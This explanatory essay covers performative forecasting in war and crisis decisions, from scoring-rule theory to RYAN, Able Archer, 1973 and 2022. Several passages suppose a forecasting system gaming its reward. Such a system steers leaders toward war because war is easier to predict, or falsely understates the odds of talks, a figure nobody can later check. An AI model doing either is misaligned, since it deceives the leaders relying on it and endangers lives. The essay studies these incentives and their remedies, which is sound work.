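Of the two correct forecasts, 5% and 98%, the Brier score favours the 98% forecast, which brings war. The expected squared error of a correct forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0196 at 98%. A system that developers reward for accuracy will therefore score better by forecasting 98%.

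This could happen without any system planning it. Suppose two governments face similar rivals, and one buys a system that forecasts 5% while the other buys one that forecasts 98%. A third government that compared the systems' scores would choose the second. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of competition among the ways forecasting systems could come to influence events in their own favour. Another is that a system might learn to compare possible forecasts by the score each would earn. These are possibilities, not observations of systems in use.

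Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting forecasts to the events already happening, and steering means changing those events. Suppose the system has been forecasting a 5% chance of war, and war has followed 5% of the time. On that record, a forecast of 98% would have an expected error of 0.9124, so a system that only learned would never choose it. If the system did issue that forecast, the leader would mobilise, and steering alone would reduce the error to 0.0196.

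Rewarding accuracy favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, which isn't always war. If mobilisation led to war 90% of the time, the expected error at that fixed point would be 0.09, and the same reward would favour the 5% forecast.

Developers often handle changing events by retraining a model on recent data. In this example, when a system starts with a forecast of 20%, war occurs 5% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 5%, where it stays. A system that starts at 40% moves to 98% and stays there. The 40% forecast was wrong in both situations, since the true chance was never 40%, but retraining makes the error permanent.

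The bank-run example has the same problem in a milder form. If the model forecasts a 65% chance of a run, the actual chance becomes 66%, and repeated retraining pushes the forecast up towards 90%. If it forecasts 55%, the actual chance becomes 54%, and retraining pushes the forecast down towards 10%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if events react weakly enough to the forecasts. For a single probability judged by squared error, this means that a one-point change in the forecast must always change the chance of the event by less than one point. In the war example, raising the forecast from 29% to 30% changes that chance by 93 points.

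Another limitation of the basic framework, which Kehrenberg and colleagues note, is that events respond to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. That may be a fair approximation for a bank with thousands of customers, but a rival that has watched three mobilisations end peacefully may react differently to the fourth.

### A forecast that prevents war

Now suppose that the government sends reinforcements if the forecast chance of war is 50% or more, and that these deter the rival, cutting the actual chance from 60% to 10%. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

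A gradual response would make a correct forecast possible again, as the proof from 1954 requires. If the chance of war fell steadily from 60% to 10% as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, a forecast of 47.5% would be a fixed point, meaning it would produce a 47.5% chance of war. The forecaster would have to know the response very precisely, though, since a forecast of 50% would reduce the chance of war to 35%. Retraining wouldn't lead to the fixed point either. Starting from 50%, the forecast would move to 35%, then keep alternating between 60% and 10%.

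With the abrupt response, a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose the system announces just under 50% four times in five, and just over 50% the rest of the time. War then happens at the following rate:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The average forecast is also about 50%. The leader learns nothing from it, because every briefing gives nearly the same number whether the chance of war is 60% or 10%. The expected squared error is about 0.25, no better than answering 50% to every question.

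If the system announced a 60% chance of war every time, it could keep the actual chance at 10%, one-fifth of the rate under the random forecasts, although its calibration would look terrible. This would work only while the leader kept believing the forecasts, and nine in ten warnings would not be followed by war.

Whether forecasters should shape predictions in this way is disputed. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi rejects two attitudes to performative forecasts: treating their influence on events as a possible benefit, and trying to counteract it. If forecasters shape predictions to bring about good results, their values may undermine the predictions' credibility, but if they always cancel out the influence, they may give up its benefits. A leader who discovered that a forecaster had inflated a risk to 60%, even with good intentions, might ignore the next warning.

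### Calibrated and useless

The random forecast in the last example is a simple case of a general result. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them. This holds even if the reaction is discontinuous and the forecaster doesn't know it in advance. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown only that a correct forecast exists when the reaction is continuous.

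Perdomo's proof treats forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. K29, one algorithm that can handle such an opponent, searches for a forecast at which past errors in similar cases cancel out. In the example above, forecasts just below 50% have been too low and forecasts just above it too high, so the algorithm would stay near 50%. After many rounds, the forecaster randomly picks one of the rules used in those rounds and applies it to the next case.

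This method can pass much stricter tests than a comparison of averages, such as separate checks on crises between nuclear powers or on forecasts in a certain range. However, K29 is guaranteed to pass only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. An inspector who separated the forecasts of 49.9% from those of 50.1% would find that war followed 60% of the first group and 10% of the second.

The method is less useful for wars than for bank loans because its guarantee depends on having many forecasts. The bound on the gap between forecasts and outcomes shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts. For the simplest test, whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, Perdomo's bound limits the gap to about 8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts, with 95% confidence. After 100 forecasts the limit is 79 points, which is too wide to be useful. The method may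 do better in practice than this worst case, but no government has a record of even 100 closely comparable crises.

Perdomo then shows that a calibrated system can still be very inaccurate. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is more than 50%. A system that switches at random between 50% and very slightly more passes every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, practically the worst possible here. A system that always forecast 0%, or always forecast 100%, would have an error of only 0.01.

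Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer events as well as match them. In the case of war, it also matters which outcome the predictor steers toward. A 0% forecast of war would lead to war one time in a hundred and a 100% forecast ninety-nine times in a hundred, but the two would be equally accurate. Perdomo notes that developers can score a model on the outcomes it leads to as well as on its errors. They would then have to decide which outcomes are better, a choice they cannot derive from the mathematics.

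### Accurate models that do harm

The war examples are invented, but doctors face a closely related problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help most.

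Suppose that the two groups are the same size and that survival changes as follows (the figures are illustrative).

| Tumour | Survival when everyone had treatment | Survival after the hospital adopts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60%, with treatment |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20%, without treatment |

A common measure of a medical model is how often it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the measure rises from 60% to 71%. The model looks better because the patients it predicted would die now die more often.

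A government could make the same mistake with mediators. If it sent them only to crises that its model rated as salvageable, some of the crises rated as hopeless might become wars that mediation would have prevented. Those wars would make the model's ranking seem more accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which acting on a model's predictions helps patients but makes the model less accurate. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients the model rates as being at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, so its predictions distinguish less well between high-risk and low-risk patients. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

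A calibration check would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But calibration would also have worsened if the model had led to better treatment and 55% had survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect. Similarly, if a vendor reports that a war forecast stayed perfectly calibrated after leaders began to act on it, their actions may have achieved nothing. The vendor could also have retrained the model, which would restore calibration and hide any harm.

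These proofs use a deliberately simple setting, with two groups of patients, one treatment, and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. Simulations of that setting produced harmful models with improved rankings without extreme assumptions about the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomised trials that give the model to some carers and not to others, and compare their patients' outcomes. Governments can't test a war forecast this way, because there are too few crises and too much at stake in each one.

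### Rewards for dishonest forecasts

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that affect the events they predict, and they call such a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. An honest forecast is therefore a fixed point.

A small example shows how the incentive fails. Suppose that the chance of war is 30% plus half of the forecast. The only fixed point is 60%, because 30% + 30% = 60%, and its expected squared error is 0.24. For any forecast *f*, the expected error simplifies to

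0.3 − 0.1*f*

The expected error falls as the forecast rises, so the system gets its best score by announcing a 100% chance of war. The actual chance is then 80%, and the expected error is 0.20. The system's score has improved even though its forecast exaggerates the chance of war by 20 points and has made war 20 points more likely.

Other scoring rules have the same weakness. The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, which reward honesty when forecasts don't influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule that strictly rewards honesty, there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. They also show that if the reaction to forecasts is smooth but otherwise random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

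The size of the misreport depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. If each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the chance of the event, as in this example, the forecast with the best Brier score can differ from the event's actual chance by up to 25 points.

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the forecast with the highest expected reward arbitrarily close to honest, provided there is a known limit on how strongly events react to forecasts. However, these rules make the rewards extremely uneven. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 67% but only a few cents when it is near 50%, and a model trained on such rewards might be poor at forecasting close calls. If there are several honest forecasts, the rules still favour either the highest or the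 lowest.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This matters for strategic forecasts because a leader usually wants to distinguish between no attack, a limited attack and a full invasion.

Developers can avoid the incentive to steer by training a system as if its forecasts had no effect, adjusting each forecast to fit the events that followed the last one. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, and the training does not favor one fixed point over another. The first forecast determines which one the system reaches, as it did when retraining led to either 5% or 98%. This is better than a system that steers toward 98%, but whether the result is peace or war still depends on an arbitrary starting point.

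### Forecasts for each action

A more promising remedy is to forecast the consequences of each action separately. In the first war example, the leader would receive two forecasts, a 5% chance of war if the government waits and a 98% chance if it mobilises. Both remain correct whatever the leader decides. A single forecast of 98% would have hidden that mobilisation was the main cause of the danger.

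*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. In its simplified model, a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. Neither forecast can be right, but a conditional forecast that cases will be few with distancing and many without it is correct.

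The method depends on the forecast influencing the event only through the action it names. If newspapers reported the 98% figure, the rival might react to the report even if the government waited. The description of the action must also be detailed enough, because "mobilise" could mean a quiet call-up of reservists or a televised parade of tanks, and the forecast might influence which of these the leader chose. Hudson suggests comparing detailed options in groups and discarding half at each step, so that a leader could find the best of 1,000 options in about ten comparisons.

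Someone also has to work out what each action causes, and historical records can mislead them. Governments tend to mobilise when war is already likely, so war might often follow mobilisation even if mobilisation usually deterred attacks. Similarly, if a system always forecasts a 70% chance of war when brigades gather at the border, nobody can tell from its records whether later wars resulted from the brigades or from the government's response to the forecast.

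*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) identifies conditions under which such records can separate the two effects. The records must include the forecasts alongside the outcomes. It would also help if the forecasts varied randomly or came in steps, such as "low" and "high". With steps, an analyst could compare crises just below a threshold with crises just above it, since they would be alike apart from the warning. Random variation would mean giving some leaders deliberately altered warnings of war, which is hard to defend. Steps are easier to accept, but a government might wait decades for enough crises near a threshold.

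A system that knows the effects of each action can still lower its expected error by misreporting them. Suppose talks have a 50% chance of preserving peace and mobilisation has a 25% chance, and the leader will choose whichever option the system rates higher. If the system reports both figures correctly, the leader holds talks, and the system's expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives talks a 20% chance, the leader mobilises, and its expected squared error falls to 0.1875 because the result of mobilisation is easier to predict. The talks never take place, so nobody will discover that the 20% figure was false.

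This is a version of an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that the usual kinds of scoring rule cannot prevent the problem when a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues extend this result to a wider class of situations, including some in which the decision-maker chooses partly at random.

One way to avoid this problem is to score the system on how good the outcome is for the leader, so that steering the leader towards a worse option doesn't raise its score. The government would then have to put numbers on peace, territory and lives before the crisis began. The system could also give inaccurate probabilities without penalty, as long as they led to the right choice. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small reward for accuracy can correct the probabilities for the chosen option, if the government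 knows roughly how much better the best option is than the second best.

Another solution is for the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen and adjust the scores to account for those chances. A false claim about talks could then be exposed, because talks might be chosen. But the options include a first strike, and no leader should promise to launch one if a random draw selects it.

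### Competition between forecasters

Hudson proposes scoring two or more systems against each other. Each system's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. A system gains no advantage by steering the leader towards an option whose result is easier to predict, because the result is easier for the other systems to predict too.

Suppose one system gives talks a 20% chance of preserving peace, another correctly gives them 50%, and both correctly give mobilisation 25%. The leader uses the more favourable forecast for each option, so he or she chooses talks. The expected squared error is 0.34 for the first system and 0.25 for the second, so the first system's false forecast makes its score 0.09 worse than its competitor's. Hudson proves that honest forecasts for the best option are the only stable result of this contest. No other symmetrical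 way of scoring the systems has this effect, so rivalry between agencies would not produce it unless somebody designed the scores for that purpose.

This rule is uncomfortable for the leader to follow. If one system gave a first strike a 90% chance of success and another gave it 40%, the leader would have to believe the 90% forecast. In theory such disagreements disappear, because the system that exaggerated would lose. Hudson accepts that a decision-maker might be unwilling to ignore half of the advice, and shows that averaging the forecasts also works when there are two systems.

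Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competitive training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

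These experiments are far simpler than an international crisis, and Hudson's proofs assume that all the systems have the same information. Intelligence agencies often have different information, and a system with poor sources could lose points even when it reports its best estimate. Two systems trained on the same records could also both wrongly predict that talks would fail. Since neither would outscore the other, the competition would not expose the error, and the leader would have no reason to try the talks.

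## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating warnings between states

Unlike a bank's depositors or a hospital's patients, a rival state makes its own forecasts. If the leader in the two-week case mobilises, the rival's analysts will study the mobilisation, and the leader's analysts will then study the rival's response.

### How precautions look like threats

Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When a state tries to make itself safer, its neighbours may feel less safe and respond in ways that can leave the first state no better off. A government can't observe a rival's intentions directly, and most weapons are useful for both defence and attack. It may therefore frighten a peaceful rival by preparing for war, or tempt an aggressive one to attack if it doesn't prepare.

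A strategic forecast can turn this dilemma into a loop:

1. The forecast chance of an attack rises from 30% to 50%, and the leader calls up reserves as a precaution.
2. The rival's analysts see the reserves but not the reason for them, and conclude that an attack may be coming.
3. The rival disperses its aircraft and moves troops forward.
4. The leader's forecasting system counts those movements as new evidence of an attack, and the forecast rises to 70%.

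How far the loop goes depends on how much each side reads into the other's preparations. Suppose that each government would put the chance of attack at 10% if the other did nothing unusual, and that each prepares in proportion to its own fears. Then, for some number *k*:

A's forecast = 10% + *k* × B's forecast

The same formula gives B's forecast from A's. If *k* is 0.5, both forecasts settle at 20%. If it is 0.8, they climb to 18%, 24% and 30% in the first three rounds and settle at 50%. At 0.9 they approach 100%, even though neither side planned to attack. But if A keeps its *k* at 0.8 and B halves its own to 0.4, A's forecast settles at 26% and B's at 21%. One government's restraint can therefore lower both forecasts, as long as the other isn't planning a war for reasons of its own.

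A government can interrupt the loop at several points. The leader can choose precautions that would be of little use in an attack, or explain the call-up to the rival and invite observers. Analysts can also ask how much of the rival's activity is a response to their own side's, but to answer that they need to know what their own side is doing. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, reports that many American officials could not match secret American military activity with the Soviet activity it might have prompted.

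### What RYAN measured

The Soviet Union tried to automate part of its warning system in a programme called RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war. He made looking for signs of a nuclear attack the KGB's top intelligence priority.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, RYAN included a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using in 1979. The model compared the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power with that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and would be dangerously inferior below 40. About 200 employees entered data on 40,000 weighted elements,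 reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, received monthly reports. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

That score measured strength, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts supplied the premise that the United States might strike if it became strong enough. Because the scores were not probabilities, nobody could check their calibration. The Board suspected that the model still influenced Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but it found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on the model.

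RYAN also gave intelligence officers lists of signs to look for. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), from the year after the Able Archer exercise, lists large numbers of cars parked at the White House, officials suddenly leaving receptions, and politicians returning early from holiday. Other signs are more directly military, such as cancelled leave and the removal of nuclear weapons from storage.

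Many of these signs could also mean that a government was afraid. Moscow should have expected to see extra guards at bases, late nights in ministries and urgent meetings between allies if Washington feared a Soviet attack. An exercise could also explain away one warning sign and count as another. The catalogue lists unusual activity by NATO staff as suspicious when no large exercise explains it, but another entry covers units kept in training areas "under the pretext" of an exercise.

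### Reports that Moscow wanted

In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything. None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed that an American surprise attack was imminent, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, but the station sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow.

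In March 1984, the KGB's London station sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, marked "of strategic importance". The information came from a British newspaper. Moscow also praised the station for a report on a local campaign for blood donors, since a country preparing for war might stockpile blood. KGB reports from the field did not usually identify their sources, so readers in Moscow might not have known how little evidence supported them. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which increased their anxiety. The CIA's 1997 study *A Cold War Conundrum* adds that the KGB abandoned its normal standards of tradecraft when it collected this intelligence.

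This loop has fewer steps than the security dilemma because it doesn't require the other side to do anything. Better software would not have fixed it, because a model that used these reports as data would have measured Moscow's demand for warnings along with any real danger.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general, Shapkin, warning East Germany's security service, the Stasi, that a large number of Western measures could mislead both services. He wanted the list to include only steps that were essential for a surprise attack, which would have excluded blood drives. That might have left few signs to watch for, since Shapkin also noted that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness and could attack without many visible preparations.

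### Able Archer 83

By the autumn of 1983, relations between the superpowers were very poor. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners calculated that these would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning of an attack, although the missiles did not have the range to reach the city.

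Soviet intelligence also noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London, both possible signs of an attack. The bases had tightened security after the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut, and the messages were about Grenada, a former British colony.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new procedures and moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

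The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes an unusually strong Soviet reaction. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and look for signs of a nuclear attack.

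Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but advised against raising American readiness to match it. The Soviet alert ended by 11 November. The Board concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack. If they had followed a rule to match every Soviet alert, the Soviets could have responded by raising their own readiness further.

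### How near war came

Historians agree that the exercise took place and that some Soviet forces went on alert, but they dispute what Soviet leaders believed. In May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that the leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later disagreed, writing that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger". But it acknowledged that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

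In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles rejects the story of a near miss. Miles argues that most of the evidence for it comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. In the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, Miles found no sign that leaders thought the exercise was cover for an attack or considered striking first. In July 1981, Andropov had privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

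Miles also argues that RYAN could not have issued a warning in 1983 because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The KGB did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Wolf's note supports this account, as it records that the KGB division responsible for RYAN was only a month old in August 1984.

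This seems to contradict the Board's description of a model that had produced monthly reports for the Politburo since 1979 or soon after. The two accounts may partly concern different things, a model that compared national power and an unfinished system for processing indicators. Either way, a monthly comparison of national power could not have revealed an attack planned for a particular week.

The lack of archival evidence isn't conclusive, because most KGB records remain closed. Documents released by the United States in 2021 suggest that a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A collection from the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, includes a Soviet military article from February 1984 that echoed the defence minister's warning that NATO exercises were hard to distinguish from an attack.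 There is good evidence that some Soviet forces prepared for a possible NATO attack, but little that the Kremlin was close to launching its own. We can only guess how dangerous an accident or an American counter-alert would have been.

### Israel's two warnings in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received intelligence that Egypt might attack in May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war was unlikely, but the army went on alert and called up some reservists. No attack came. The alert had been expensive, and Zeira appeared to have been right.

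When Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again that autumn, Zeira still thought war unlikely. Egypt had held many exercises and presented this build-up as another exercise. Israel did not begin a large-scale mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

It is still unclear why there was no war in May. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later described the preparations as a deception, but other accounts suggest that Egypt postponed a real attack, partly because Syria wasn't ready. The alert might also have contributed to a postponement. If so, the warning was self-defeating, and Israel drew the wrong lesson from its success. If Sadat was bluffing, the warning was a false alarm. In either case, Israeli officials saw a costly alert followed by peace, which gave them a reason to doubt the next warning.

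### The American warnings of 2022

The United States hoped that its warnings about Ukraine would be self-defeating. In December 2021, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. Over the next two months they publicly described pretexts that Russia might invent, including a staged video of an attack. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council on 17 February 2022 that the United States would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong, but Russia invaded a week later.

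The warnings were accurate, but they did not prevent the war. President Biden had threatened severe sanctions but ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, so the warnings exposed Russia's plan without making it much harder to carry out. They may have made Russia's pretexts less believable and helped allies agree on sanctions quickly. It is unknown whether they delayed the invasion, and there is no good evidence that they provoked it, since Russia had been massing troops for months.

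Ukraine's government faced a version of the security dilemma. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. Ukraine called up reservists only just before the invasion and announced a general mobilisation after it began. Mobilising earlier might have saved territory or given Moscow a more convincing excuse to invade.

In May 1973, Israel took costly military precautions against a possible attack and can't tell whether they prevented one. In 2022, the United States relied mainly on publicizing its forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine. The publicity didn't prevent the invasion, so the forecast was easy to check. If Vladimir Putin had called off the invasion at the last moment, many people would have accused American intelligence agencies of raising a false alarm, and the agencies would have had great difficulty proving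 otherwise.

### Scoring a warning that was heeded

A warning that leads a government to prevent an attack also removes the best evidence that the warning was right. Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence, called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy.

The size of the problem depends on how well precautions work. Suppose analysts believe there is a 60% chance that a rival intends to attack, and a full alert would deter three out of four such attacks. Peace would then follow an alert 85% of the time: 40% because the rival had no plan, and 45% because the alert deterred it. If peace does follow, the chance that the rival had intended to attack is

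0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The peaceful outcome should therefore lower the analysts' estimate only from 60% to 53%. Someone who recorded a false alarm would lower it to zero, which would be correct only if alerts never deterred anyone. If alerts always worked, the estimate should stay at 60%. Nobody knows how often alerts work, and every case that might help to estimate this has the same ambiguity.

This is also a problem for AI training data. A developer who labels May 1973 "no war" may teach a model to ignore the signs that preceded the alert.

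Some parts of a warning are easier to check than others. If a forecast also includes a prediction that the rival will issue live ammunition by Tuesday, analysts may be able to check that before their own government reacts. The rival's archives might eventually reveal its intentions, but after four decades Soviet archives have not settled the argument about Able Archer.

### Forecasting systems on both sides

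No public evidence shows that two governments' AI systems have driven each other towards war, so their possible effects are conjecture. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists speed, miscalculation by machines and the bypassing of human barriers to escalation among the risks researchers have raised.

Faster forecasting can leave governments less time to interrupt the loop. In the earlier example with a *k* of 0.8, the forecasts take about ten rounds to rise from 10% to 45%. If each round takes two days, the rise takes nearly three weeks, which is long enough to send an envoy. If both governments update their forecasts and adjust their forces every hour, it takes less than a day. However, faster forecasts don't always lead to faster decisions. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, hosted a simulated Taiwan crisis in which players delayed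 decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

Two states' systems could also respond to each other's outputs indirectly. If state A goes on alert because of its forecast, state B's system will count the alert and raise its own forecast, and A's system will then count B's response. Unless each government enters the reasons for its own forces' movements into its system, both sides may mistake reactions to their own moves for new evidence. Humans can make the same mistake, and the American officials might have made it when they could not match their own side's activity with the Soviet response.

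This could get worse if rival governments use models trained on much the same histories of war, which cover crises that escalated more fully than those that ended quietly. If both models overestimated the initial danger by five points, the forecasts in the example would settle at 75% instead of 50%. If only A's model made the error, A's forecast would settle at 64% and B's at 61%. If both models underestimated the danger, both sides would stay calmer but could be unprepared for a real attack.

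The data shortage described earlier is extreme for nuclear crises. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one.

Automation can also make signals harder to interpret. When an aircraft crosses a border, the other side wants to know whether a leader ordered it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that this will become harder to judge as software does more of the work. It cites research suggesting that security experts are less forgiving of mistakes by AI-directed systems than of human errors such as an accidental shoot-down. A leader who blamed a border incident on software might therefore anger the other side more than one who blamed human error.

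Leaders may change their behavior when they learn that a rival has predicted it. A president who learned that a rival's system expected a retreat might escalate to avoid looking weak, or might stage a troop withdrawal before attacking. Nine days before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia announced that some units were returning to base. The announcement did not change the American forecast, but it shows that a government can respond to a public prediction by trying to discredit it. A prediction could also give a leader a reason to hold back, since calling off an attack would embarrass the forecaster.

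### Seeing a rival's fear

The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. They argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand an adversary's point of view, including its fears, because its analysis is detached. Frightened leaders easily notice a rival's threats but forget that their own actions may look threatening. Software could describe how a mobilisation would look to the rival, or suggest peaceful explanations for the rival's actions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly expects AI to affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

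In 1983, a week after NATO's Able Archer exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to do it. An adviser, human or AI, who had made the same point before the exercise could have given NATO's officers the guidance they lacked.

But there is little evidence that current models would give such advice reliably, and in the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, language models never made a concession. Calm advice can also misread the rival. In early October 1973, Israeli intelligence attributed Syria's build-up partly to fear of an Israeli attack, since Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. On 5 October, Israel asked the United States to assure the Arab governments that Israel had no plans to attack, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

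The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that analysts set out each major interpretation of a rival's behaviour, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, they might have thought Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda but still advised NATO to make its exercises less alarming in case the fear was real. In October 1973, Israel's leaders could have believed that Syria was probably afraid and still called up more reserves several days earlier. That might have frightened Syria further, but it would have left Israel much less exposed if the reassuring explanation was wrong.

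## Does acting on an AI forecast leave no one responsible?

In April 1974 Israel's Agranat Commission published its first findings on why the army had been unprepared for war the previous October. It recommended removing the army's chief of staff and Eli Zeira, the intelligence chief who had thought war unlikely. It did not blame the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because it found he had no duty to order precautions beyond those his generals proposed. Many Israelis disagreed, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, resigned that month.

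The commission could question Zeira about his reasoning. If software had produced the same estimate, there would have been no human forecaster to dismiss, and Dayan could still have offered the same defence. Some philosophers have argued that nobody is responsible in situations like this.

### The argument for a gap

Applied to a strategic forecast, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over the act that caused it and knew enough about what they were doing.
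2. A leader cannot assess the grounds for an opaque forecast, and so does not know enough.
3. No analyst, integrator or developer controls the decision.
4. The machine is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) made the original argument about machines that learn while they operate. We usually hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. The manual transfers control to the operator by explaining what to expect. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted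 this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, uses similar reasoning about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers of the risk, or if the weapon learned to make choices they could not foresee. The officer who deployed it is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets. The weapon is not responsible either, because it does not suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to answer for what they do.

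### When the machine only advises

The lift and the weapon act on their own, so the people around them lose control. Because a forecasting system does not act, the leader in the two-week case can still wait, mobilise or strike. The argument for a responsibility gap therefore has to rest mainly on what the leader knows.

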